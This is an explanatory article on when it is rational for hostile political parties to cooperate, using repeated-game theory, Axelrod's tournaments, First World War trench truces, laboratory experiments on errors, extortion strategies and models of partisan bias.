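# When it is rational to cooperate with political opponents believed to be hostile

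## Cooperation between political enemies as a repeated game

Political parties that distrust each other still have to negotiate budgets, write election rules, vote on each other's nominees and sometimes govern together. Each time, a party can use an advantage over its rival or hold back. Political scientists, economists and biologists have studied this kind of choice mainly through game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. The branch most relevant to rival parties covers repeated games, where the same players keep meeting and each can respond to what the other did before. In its most widely read work, *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod asked how cooperation could arise among self-interested players with nobody above them to enforce it.

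Suppose, for example, that party A draws the electoral districts in some regions of a country and party B draws them in others. Either party can gain seats without gaining votes by redrawing its maps to pack the other's voters into a few districts or spread them thinly across many. In game theory terms, a party cooperates if it leaves its maps unchanged and defects if it redraws them. Should A cooperate if it believes that B is hostile?

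### Four kinds of hostility

Whether it is rational for A to cooperate with B depends on what A believes about B, because "hostile" can mean at least four things. B may simply want policies that A opposes. B's politicians and voters may dislike A's and enjoy seeing them lose. B may be an unconditional defector that will redraw its electoral maps whatever A does. Or B may prefer that both sides redraw their maps than that neither does.

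B can answer restraint with restraint even if it dislikes A and opposes A's policies. A party that detests its rival can still see that it keeps more seats when the rival does not redraw the district maps. Axelrod's framework allows for this because the payoffs already include whatever one player feels about the other's interests. Ill will therefore matters only if it is strong enough to change how B ranks the outcomes. B might enjoy A's losses and still prefer that both parties leave the maps alone rather than both redraw them.

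A gains nothing from restraint toward an unconditional defector or a party that prefers open conflict, but the two differ in what might change them. A party may defect unconditionally because its leaders look no further than the next election, because they have promised their members a fight, or because they are certain that A will cheat. Such a party might still be better off under a truce, and new leaders or better information could turn it into a conditional cooperator, which cooperates if the other side does. A party that really prefers conflict will keep fighting until the stakes change, because it is not making a mistake.

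### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and deadlock

The game has four possible payoffs. T (temptation) is what a party gets by defecting while the other cooperates, R (reward) is what each gets if both cooperate, P (punishment) is what each gets if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) is what a party gets by cooperating while the other defects. In his standard illustration, Axelrod sets T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

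| | B leaves its maps alone | B redraws |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves its maps alone** | A gets R = 3, B gets R = 3 | A gets S = 0, B gets T = 5 |
| **A redraws** | A gets T = 5, B gets S = 0 | A gets P = 1, B gets P = 1 |

Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. If B leaves its maps alone, A gets 5 by redrawing and 3 by holding back. If B redraws, A gets 1 by redrawing too and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by redrawing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. The usual definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two conditions and the same four numbers.

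A fight over maps may not be a prisoner's dilemma, because a legislature has a fixed number of seats and every seat that A gains is one that somebody else loses. Axelrod points out that if players care only about their gain relative to the other, the game becomes zero-sum, and constant defection is the only sensible strategy however long the game lasts. In the table, a party that counted only its lead over the other would score 5 for exploiting, −5 for being the victim, and 0 for both mutual restraint and mutual conflict, so it would have no reason to prefer a truce. For R to exceed P, a map war has to leave both parties with losses that neither recovers, such as years of lawsuits, sitting members running in unfamiliar districts, or disgusted voters.

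If those costs are large enough, or if a party values stable rules for their own sake, R may exceed T. The game is then a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. With T = 3, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, A prefers to hold back if B does, and would redraw only for fear that B will. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, holding back is worth 5p to A and redrawing is worth 3p + (1 − p). A should therefore hold back whenever p is above one third, even if it thinks B will probably redraw.

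Now suppose that one party controls far more of the district maps than the other and expects to come out well ahead if both redraw them. That party prefers mutual defection (P) to mutual restraint (R), with payoffs of, say, T = 5, P = 3, R = 1 and S = 0. Game theorists call this deadlock. No strategy of A's, including the threat of retaliation, can bring such a party to lasting mutual restraint, because it gets at least 3 per round by always defecting, but only 1 per round under a truce.

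| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | What could produce mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Repeated play with a believable penalty |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Cooperate | Defect | Confidence that the other will cooperate |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect | Defect | Only a change in the payoffs |

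In a single round, a party will defect if it is in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, or if it is in a stag hunt and fears the other side will defect. Party A can see party B's moves but has to guess B's payoffs. Those payoffs may differ from A's, since one side can be in a prisoner's dilemma while the other is in deadlock.

The harm from misjudging the game depends on the mistake. Suppose B is in a stag hunt and A takes it for a prisoner's dilemma. A will threaten B to deter a redraw that B was not tempted to make, and the threats may convince B that A is about to redraw. If they do, both redraw and get 1 a round instead of 5. If A instead mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, it offers reassurance and no penalty to a party that prefers exploiting A to a truce, and gets 0 each time while B gets 5. A party that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for deadlock never tries for a truce it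 could have had. A party that mistakes deadlock for a prisoner's dilemma loses P − S on every overture, so its loss is small if it stops after the first but grows if it keeps trying.

In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, the philosophers of science Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) think it quite plausible that scholars often use the prisoner's dilemma because it is famous, even when a stag hunt or another coordination game would fit the case better.

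### How much the future has to matter

In a prisoner's dilemma that the parties play once, A should redraw whether or not B is hostile. The same holds if they play a fixed number of rounds and both know the number. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because there is no future cooperation to protect. Both can foresee that, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, which is why cooperation requires a game with no known end.

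Cooperation also requires players to give enough weight to future rounds. The discount factor, written δ (Axelrod writes w), is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If A's leaders value a seat after the next round of map-drawing at 90 percent of a seat today, and see a 60 percent chance of another round against B, their δ is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

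How high must δ be? The clearest case is the strategy that game theorists call grim trigger and Axelrod calls permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect for ever. Suppose B plays it. If A always cooperates, A receives R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If A defects now, it receives T once and then P for ever, since from that point on B always defects and A's best reply is to do the same:

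T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 1/2 for A to do as well by cooperating as by defecting. At exactly 1/2, cooperation and defection are both worth 6. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so A should take the seats now. Waiting to defect later does not help, because A faces the same comparison in every round until somebody breaks the truce.

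The numerator is what a party gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between its payoffs from exploiting the rival and from mutual conflict. A larger payoff from exploitation raises the threshold, which reaches 3/4 when T = 9. Milder conflict also raises it, because the penalty for cheating is easier to bear. If the payoff from mutual conflict is 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. When P exceeds R, the fraction exceeds 1, no δ can satisfy the condition, and the game becomes deadlock. A party that counts only its lead over the rival can't meet the condition either, because its scores of 5, 0, 0 and −5 give a threshold of exactly 1. In a stag hunt, the fraction is negative, so any δ is high enough, provided both sides expect cooperation.

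Each party has to pass this test with its own payoffs and its own δ. Grim trigger imposes the harshest penalty available in a prisoner's dilemma, since a player can always secure at least P by defecting. If permanent retaliation would not deter a party, no gentler response will, including tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move. In practice, the defect of grim trigger is that one misunderstanding ends cooperation for good.

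Axelrod applied the reasoning to the United States Congress, where senators had a long-standing custom of repaying favours. In the first forty years of the republic, about 40 percent of members left every two years; by the time of the book, 20 percent or less did. If departures are independent, the chance that two given members both return rises from 36 percent to 64 percent. With the standard payoffs and no other discounting, that takes the pair past the threshold of 1/2. The arithmetic is an illustration, and Axelrod says only that continued dealings are necessary for cooperation. But it explains why he describes the foundation of cooperation, in a condensed version of the book's argument, as "not really trust, but the durability of the relationship."

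Even when δ is high, A's best strategy depends on B's. A does best by always defecting against an unconditional defector and never defecting against grim trigger. It follows that no strategy is best against every opponent when the future matters enough, which is Axelrod's first formal proposition. Chess players can safely plan for the reply they fear most, because one side's gain is the other's loss. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same caution leads A to defect from the start, and a rival that would have cooperated then retaliates. Axelrod therefore warns players against assuming that the other side is malicious.

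### Many stable outcomes, including permanent conflict

The grim-trigger condition shows that cooperation can last, but not that it will. Under a general result known as the folk theorem, cooperation is only one of many outcomes that players can sustain. Axelrod's memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation* (2023), explains that if the future matters enough to the players, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself by defecting.

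With the standard payoffs that guarantee is 1 a round, so two patient parties can sustain many different arrangements. They can sustain full mutual restraint at 3 each. They can also sustain a lopsided truce in which B redraws in every fourth round and A does not retaliate. A then averages 2.25 and B 3.5, and A will accept this if it expects any protest to bring on permanent conflict at 1 a round. Northcott and Alexandrova make the same point against quick uses of the model. The repeated game has many equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), so knowing that two parties are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is not enough to predict that they will cooperate.

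Permanent mutual defection is one of these equilibria, whatever the value of δ. If B always redraws, holding back for one round lowers A's payoff from P to S and changes nothing that B does later. The same is true for B if A always redraws. Both parties may prefer a truce, but neither can do better by changing its conduct alone. This makes it hard to infer hostility from a rival's record, because a long run of defections could come from an unconditional defector, a party in deadlock, or two conditional cooperators who have each learned to expect defection.

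### Truces between the trenches

Axelrod's main historical case is cooperation that nobody could attribute to goodwill. In many quiet sectors of the Western Front in the First World War, British, French and German units spared each other for long periods, against their commanders' wishes. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth had documented this "live and let live" system from soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs, and Axelrod interpreted it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

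On this reading, the players were battalions of about a thousand men facing each other across a few hundred yards. Each could shoot to kill or shoot to miss. Killing weakened the enemy, which would help if headquarters ordered a major battle in the sector, so each battalion did better by shooting to kill whether or not the other side did the same. Yet both preferred mutual restraint to killing each other. For the high commands, the war was close to zero-sum. Allied strategy relied on attrition, and equal losses counted as progress because Germany would run out of men first. Two battalions could therefore have reason to keep a truce even though their armies did not.

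Restraint often began by accident. In late 1914 both sides brought up rations after dark at about the same time, and stopped firing while they did. Bad weather had a similar effect. After the armies court-martialled some soldiers and punished whole battalions for arranging open truces, the understandings became unspoken. One soldier observed in 1915 that it would be easy to shell the road behind the German trenches, which was crowded with ration wagons, but that the Germans would then do the same to the British.

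The truce between the trenches lasted because soldiers showed they were ready to end it. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole through it, to show that they could hit a man's head. Soldiers often answered a breach with two or three shots for each one fired at them. Battalions rotated out of the line roughly every eight days, but the truce survived because the departing men explained the local rules to their replacements. It broke down when headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches. Commanders could not check whether a rifleman was aiming to hit, but they could check a raid because it produced either prisoners or casualties, and no battalion could fake one in collusion with the enemy.

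The soldiers who cooperated across the trenches of the First World War were hostile to each other in every ordinary sense, but some of their hostility softened as they cooperated. Axelrod quotes a British officer who remembered a German soldier from a Saxon unit climbing onto the parapet after a salvo to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery.

Scholars dispute how far the episode supports the theory. In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), the American statistician and political scientist Andrew Gelman argued that the soldiers were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma. Gelman and Basbøll argue in *When do stories work?* (2014) that a soldier who fired his rifle could make himself a target, so it was safer to keep down and not shoot, whatever the enemy was doing. In terms of the four payoffs, R is then greater than T, and S is greater than P. Neither retaliation nor a long future is needed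 to explain why soldiers held back, and the remaining question is how commanders got anyone to fight.

Part of this disagreement is over whether the player was the individual soldier or the battalion. Killing an enemy gives the whole battalion some benefit in the next battle, but the man who fires bears the risk. Gelman's account fits the lone rifleman well but the artillery less well, because gunners sat far behind the line and could shell the enemy at little risk to themselves. The infantry tried to win over the artillery's forward observers and asked them not to start trouble. Northcott and Alexandrova add a detail from Ashworth that looks like deliberate reciprocity. When enemy artillery shelled them, infantry had their own gunners shell the opposing infantry, so that those men would press their own artillery to stop.

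Northcott and Alexandrova nonetheless object that Axelrod supports his ranking of the payoffs with only a brief and informal argument, and that his analysis cannot explain why most of the front had no truce. By their reading of Ashworth, truces held about a quarter of the time; Axelrod, citing the same pages, reports about a third of British tours in the trenches. Ashworth himself explains the absence of truces largely by the difference between elite units, which seldom made them, and ordinary ones. The soldiers also understood reciprocity well without a model. Axelrod partly concedes the point in his memoir, where he describes the trenches as an illustration picked from a huge number of possible historical events, which was never expected to convince anyone. In his 1984 book he had a more ambitious aim, to explain how the truces began, how they lasted and why they collapsed.

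The trench case still supports the modest claim that bitter enemies can restrain themselves without liking or trusting each other. It is weaker evidence that the threat of retaliation was always what restrained them, and that difference matters to a party judging its rival. B's legislators may be leaving their maps alone because a redraw would take away voters they need to keep their own seats. A would then be wrong to think that its threats restrained them, or that honoring its own side of the bargain will make them continue. Gelman and Basbøll suggest looking beyond the players for outsiders who benefit from conflict and have the power to change the rules. In the trenches, that outsider was headquarters, which ordered raids. For B's legislators, it could be a national leadership that wants the extra seats and can see whether they have drawn the new map.

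## Which conditional strategies do well: tournaments, errors and evolution

Since no strategy is best against every opponent, a party that is unsure of its rival needs one that does reasonably well against many. To find one, Axelrod invited people around 1980 to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time, and the program with the highest average score won. The winner among the 14 entries was tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit-for-tat also won a second tournament of 63 programs, in which entrants did not know how long the matches would last and so could not plan to defect in the final round, when the other player could no longer retaliate.

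Tit-for-tat never outscores the player it is facing, because it defects only after the other side has. With Axelrod's payoffs, it can't finish a match more than 5 points behind. It won the tournaments because it lost so little to hostile programs while earning close to 3 points a round with cooperative ones. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it goes back to cooperating when the other side does, it does not try to beat its opponent, and it is simple enough for an opponent to work out.

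### Rerunning the tournament

Axelrod played each pairing only five times, so luck could have decided the ranking. Knight and colleagues used the surviving code of all 63 programs to repeat the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had finished third in the original, won about 31 percent. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.88 points a round and Borufsen's program averaged 2.86.

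Borufsen's program is close to what a wary party might want. It mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it has rules for ending cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated. If the opponent looks random or mostly uncooperative, it switches to defecting. Parties rarely get that much data; if they redraw electoral maps once a decade, for example, 25 rounds take 250 years.

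The field of entrants also favoured tit-for-tat. Players cooperated in 75 percent of moves on average, and Knight and colleagues point out that many authors knew the first tournament's result and wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or worked well with it. When the researchers added one to four newer strategies to the original field, tit-for-tat still won 61 to 85 percent of the tournaments. When they added all the entries from a later tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, it fell to fourth, behind Borufsen's program and two relatives of tit-for-tat that were more forgiving. In a field of 272 strategies, the best of the original 63 was Borufsen's program, which came only 16th. Machine learning had produced most of the leading strategies, which cooperated with each other and exploited weaker players.

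Tit-for-tat is therefore a good choice for party A if A thinks that most parties in B's position would reciprocate. If B always defects, A loses P − S in the first round and after that does as well as anyone can against B. Tit-for-tat has a more serious problem when A and B are both willing to cooperate.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose both parties play tit-for-tat and have a truce over electoral maps. In round 2, A redraws a map by mistake, or redraws it because a court ordered a change and B takes this for a grab. From then on each party faithfully copies the other:

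| Round | A | B | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates, copying B | Defects, copying A | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects, copying B | Cooperates, copying A | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates, copying B | Defects, copying A | 0, 5 |

The parties now take turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can end the feud, and that mistake is just as likely to lead to mutual defection, at 1 point each, as to restore cooperation. Over a very long match, they spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternating retaliation. That averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if each chose by coin toss. The average is the same however rare the mistakes are, because when mistakes are rarer, feuds start less often but last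 longer.

Knight and colleagues reran the original field with a 1 percent chance that each move would flip. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit-for-tat dropped from first place to below Borufsen's program, which came 10th. They acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because many entrants would have programmed a way to handle errors if Axelrod's rules had included them.

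### Three ways to repair a truce

**Generous tit-for-tat** always answers cooperation with cooperation, but sometimes answers defection with cooperation too. How often can A afford to do this? Suppose A forgives each defection with probability q. B might try to exploit A by defecting in one round and cooperating in the next. B's defections then earn T, because each one follows a round in which B cooperated. B's cooperative moves earn R if A forgives and S if it does not. The trick gains B nothing if the two rounds together pay no more than two rounds of honest cooperation:

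T + qR + (1 − q)S ≤ 2R, so q ≤ (2R − S − T) / (R − S).

B might instead defect every time and earn T whenever A forgives and P whenever it does not. That is no better than a truce if

qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, so q ≤ (R − P) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two limits are 1/3 and 1/2. A has to stay within both, so A can forgive up to one defection in three. If both parties forgive at that rate, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes.

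These limits assume that B cares about the next round as much as this one. A party can safely forgive defections only if its rival expects to be around for a long time. If B's δ is 0.9, A can forgive only about one defection in four, and at 2/3 A can't forgive any. Below 2/3, even strict tit-for-tat fails to stop B from alternating between defection and cooperation, although grim trigger would still work down to 1/2.

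**Win-stay, lose-shift** repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and changes it if it earned P or S, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Two players using this strategy recover quickly from a mistake. If A defects by accident, A earns T and B earns S, so both defect in the next round. Both then earn P and return to cooperating. But the strategy does poorly against hostile rivals. Against an unconditional defector, it keeps cooperating every second round and averages 0.5 points per round. It also fails to deter cheating under Axelrod's payoffs. A rival that cheats once gets 5 points and then 1, while a rival that keeps cooperating gets 3 and then 3, so cheating is better for any rival that values later points even slightly less.

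**Tit-for-two-tats** retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single mistake doesn't trigger retaliation. Axelrod found that it would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered it. But a rival that recognizes A's strategy can defect in every other round without being punished.

| Strategy | What happens after one mistake, if both parties use it | A's average against an unconditional defector | The most that a patient rival can average against A |
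|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Endless alternating retaliation | 1 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | Two retaliations on average | 0.67 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Nothing | 1 | 4 |

These averages are for long matches with the standard payoffs. Because they are more tolerant, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift both lose more to an unconditional defector. Tit-for-two-tats avoids this extra loss, but a rival can exploit it by never defecting twice in a row. Which risk matters most depends on the kind of hostility A expects from B.

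A party can also base its response on a longer record of the other side's moves. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, worked out which strategies of this kind can sustain full cooperation. Their rule is simplest in a game where each cooperative move costs the mover c and gives the other side b. If A counts how many times B has defected in the last n rounds, each defection must lower A's chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb). If b is twice c and A looks back over four rounds, each defection must lower that chance by at least one eighth, so A can respond mildly to a single mistake and more strongly to repeated defection.

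### What people do when moves can go wrong

The largest body of evidence on how people handle such errors comes from laboratory experiments. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money against anonymous partners. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8. In most treatments the computer reversed each player's intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's, so they could not tell a partner's deliberate defection from an accidental one.

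Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. The researchers also ran the most generous version with an error rate of 1/16 and with no errors. This is how people played in their last four games:

| Benefit divided by cost | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation right after the partner's first defection | Estimated share who always defected |
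|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 14% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 23% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 5% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 7% |

(For the lowest benefit, the paper has 17 percent in its text and 29 percent in a table.)

In games with errors, and benefits large enough to support cooperation, people let a first defection pass 63 to 77 percent of the time. Without errors, in this experiment and two earlier ones that Fudenberg and colleagues reanalysed, they did so 13 to 42 percent of the time. Many subjects explained that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. This leniency also earned slightly more than immediate retaliation. When the benefit was four times the cost, tit-for-two-tats earned an expected 29.7 points a game against the strategies people were actually using, compared with 29.0 for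 tit-for-tat and 21.0 for always defecting. Nobody seems to have used win-stay, lose-shift, which would have done badly in every treatment.

The low-benefit treatment gave the opposite result. Always defecting was the most common strategy and scored highest, with an expected 3.7 points a game against 2.4 for tit-for-tat. Cooperation could have been sustained if moves never went wrong, since with payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and −2 grim trigger then needs a δ of only 2/3, and the players had 7/8. But errors at a rate of one in eight removed every cooperative equilibrium. Each accident either sets off an undeserved punishment or goes unpunished, which makes cheating safer, and the gain from the truce was too small to make up for either. A party that expects frequent misunderstandings with B should therefore first consider how much the truce is worth, because if the gain is small, patience will gradually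 leave it worse off.

When the benefit of cooperating was four times the cost, nearly a quarter of the players still defected all the time, and they lost a lot by it. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players never found out how much they could have gained by cooperating. About 16 percent of the subjects in that treatment defected in more than 85 percent of all their rounds, so they saw very little of how others would have responded to cooperation. Always defecting is the right strategy if everyone else always defects, but someone who acts on that belief gets few chances to learn that it is wrong. A party that has treated its rival as hostile for twenty years can have the same difficulty learning whether the rival would cooperate.

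In a follow-up, *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) kept the errors but showed players what their partner had meant to do. Cooperation rose to the level of games without errors, even when the benefit of cooperating was low. More than two thirds of the players responded only to intentions, and they went back to simple strategies with short memories. Much of the leniency in the first experiment apparently came from players having to guess at their partner's motives. A political party can therefore benefit from credibly explaining its moves, for example by pointing to the court order behind a new electoral map.

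FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate the first experiment, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, which Camerer and colleagues did successfully in 2016. The result is harder to apply to politics, because the players knew the exact error rate and knew that a machine caused the errors. Party A has to estimate how often B makes honest mistakes, and B has good reason to pass off a deliberate defection as one. Some of the subjects reported doing this, cooperating at first and then defecting in the hope that their partner would blame the computer.

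### How reciprocity spreads among defectors

Evolutionary models ask which strategies survive when players copy success. The standard tool is the replicator equation. If a share x of the population uses a strategy that earns f, and the population as a whole earns an average of f̄, then the share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

A strategy spreads if it scores above average and dies out if it scores below. This happens through reproduction in biology and presumably through imitation in politics, as when a state party copies a tactic that worked elsewhere.

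Suppose some players in a large population use tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, with the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9. Over a whole match, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. A lone tit-for-tat player therefore gets 9 while everyone else gets 10, and it disappears. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat and players meet at random, tit-for-tat earns 9 + 21x on average and defection earns 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat spreads once x is above 1/17, or about 6 percent.

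Reciprocators can start from fewer than that if they deal with each other often enough. A small cluster does better than the surrounding defectors if its members play more than one in 21 of their matches against each other. The threshold is low because a reciprocator loses only 1 point against a defector but gains 20 with another reciprocator.

More forgiving strategies do better in later stages. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes an influential simulation that began with 99 random strategies, each responding only to the opponent's last move, plus one very close to tit-for-tat. The near-tit-for-tat strategy did well for a long time and then declined, and generous tit-for-tat drove everything else to extinction. The paper proves a similar result for a population with three strategies, but only for some starting mixtures.

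Too much generosity can also undermine cooperation. In a population of reciprocators nobody is cheating, so players who do not retaliate do as well as the rest, and their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors then return to exploit them. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, finds that populations typically lose cooperation this way, but that large populations can sustain it if players change strategy at random often enough. With 100 players and one random change in 10,000 updates, many prisoner's dilemmas remained stuck at low payoffs. With 1,000 players and one random change in 100 updates, every prisoner's dilemma he tested reached the highest possible payoff. Frequent random changes keep producing reciprocators who can break up a population of defectors, and in a large population they also maintain a mixture of strategies that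 slows the drift into leniency. In small populations, more frequent changes make cooperation less stable.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that many simple strategies can force an unfair share out of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For decades, most of this research had assumed that none could. These strategies cooperate with a probability that depends only on what each side did in the previous round.

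Suppose B uses one of their examples. After a round of mutual cooperation, B cooperates again with probability 11/13. If A has just exploited it, B cooperates with probability 1/2. If B has just exploited A, it cooperates with probability 7/26, and after mutual defection it never does. Write CC, CD, DC and DD for the share of rounds with each outcome, B's move first. Over a long match, B must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so

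(2/13)CC + (1/2)CD = (7/26)DC, or 4CC + 13CD = 7DC.

Each side's surplus is what it earns above the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, B's surplus is 2CC − CD + 4DC, and A's is 2CC + 4CD − DC. Three times A's surplus minus B's is 4CC + 13CD − 7DC, which is zero by the first equation. B's surplus is therefore three times A's, whatever A does.

A's best reply is to cooperate every time. B then defects in 4 rounds out of 11, and B averages 3.73 while A averages 1.91. Resisting would leave A worse off, with 1 instead of 1.91. Tit-for-tat is the fair member of the same family, with a ratio of one to one.

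An extortionate rival, B, keeps enough of its deals that A would be worse off leaving them and breaks the rest, so it is neither a conditional cooperator nor an unconditional defector. Whether A should put up with this depends on whether B can change. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. If B is watching A's response and might settle for less, A can refuse to cooperate and take the loss in the hope of better terms. If B has committed itself and stopped paying attention, A only loses by refusing.

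Laboratory results fit that reasoning. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long and people knew they were facing a computer, which had no pride to hurt and would not change its strategy. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

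Extortion does poorly in an evolving population. When two extortioners meet, they soon get stuck at 1 point each, because neither cooperates after a round of mutual defection. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that the whole family of strategies that includes extortion is unstable under evolution, and that even being able to recognise its own kind would protect it only until its opponents adapted.

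### Partners and rivals

Murase and Baek (2020) explain in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* that most well-known strategies act either as partners or as rivals. A partner earns R with its own kind and never lets an opponent earn more than R, so an opponent can do no better than cooperate. A rival never earns less than its opponent. Extortion and always defecting are both rival strategies. Tit-for-tat is a partner if δ is high enough, and generous tit-for-tat is one if it stays within the limits on forgiveness given above. Tit-for-two-tats is neither, because an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 4 points a round against it.

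Tit-for-tat can fully be both a partner and a rival only in an endless match between perfectly patient players. A partner has to offer cooperation first, which can mean losing that round. A rival can't take that risk, so two rivals never begin to cooperate, even if both would prefer a truce.

Murase and Baek note that partners do well in large populations and rivals in head-to-head matches. They searched through strategies with longer memories and found some that combine the two roles. They recommend one called CAPRI, named after its rules (cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect in all other cases). It cooperates with a like-minded player, accepts punishment for its own mistakes, punishes the other player's, and still never falls behind its opponent in the long run. For a party, accepting punishment is the least familiar of these rules and perhaps the most useful. If A redraws a map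 by mistake and doesn't retaliate when B redraws one in return, the feud in the table above ends after a single retaliation.

### Cooperation that stops at the party line

Another group of models lets players judge each other by a label instead of by past behaviour, as in the models so far. In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) simulated agents that carry one of several arbitrary markers and play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, so they can't base their choices on each other's past behaviour. *Agent-Based Model for the Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, a version of the model in the online library CoMSES, uses a grid and four markers. Each agent inherits one rule for neighbours with its own marker and another for neighbours with a different one, so it can cooperate with everyone, with nobody, only with its own group or only with outsiders. Agents that collect more benefits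 are more likely to reproduce.

Favouring one's own group became widespread under many conditions and supported high levels of cooperation, even though no two agents would interact again. If partisans resemble these agents, their hostility toward the other party could arise without any grievance, and that party's record of cooperation would not reduce it.

Two later papers weaken that reading considerably. Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, argues that the model explains little about ethnocentrism because agents meet only their immediate neighbours, who are mostly their own clones. Agents that help their neighbours are therefore mostly helping copies of themselves, and the marker makes little difference. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* removed the groups from the model and got more cooperation. It also found that the original results depend on assumptions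 about geography. The simulation therefore shows that group bias can spread alongside cooperation, but not that people need an out-group to cooperate with their own side.

Kawakatsu, Lelkes and colleagues (2021) include political parties in their model in *Interindividual cooperation mediated by partisanship complicates Madison's cure for "mischiefs of faction"*. James Madison had argued that a large republic with many different interests would be safer from factions. In the model, people hold opinions on many issues, play cooperation games with those who share their interests, and imitate successful others. Partisan bias makes them less willing to learn from the other party. A wider range of interests does help, but strong partisan bias undoes the benefit and splits the population into factions. When the bias becomes extreme, individuals cooperate more with each other, which entrenches the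 division. The danger is greatest in the model when people take their interests and opinions mainly from their peers and explore little on their own.

That result complicates the argument that cooperation is good in itself. To members of party A, a highly partisan society can feel very cooperative, because they deal almost entirely with each other and reliably help each other. A leader who proposes a deal with B puts some of this cooperation within A at risk, and the payoffs of the game between A and B don't include that loss.

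### When there are only two players

Most of these evolutionary results depend on the presence of other players, which a contest between two parties lacks. In the example with δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat earned 9 points against a defector that earned 14, but it spread because its users earned 30 from each other. If A plays tit-for-tat, B always defects, and there is no one else to play, A gets 9, B gets 14, and anyone who copies the more successful party will copy B.

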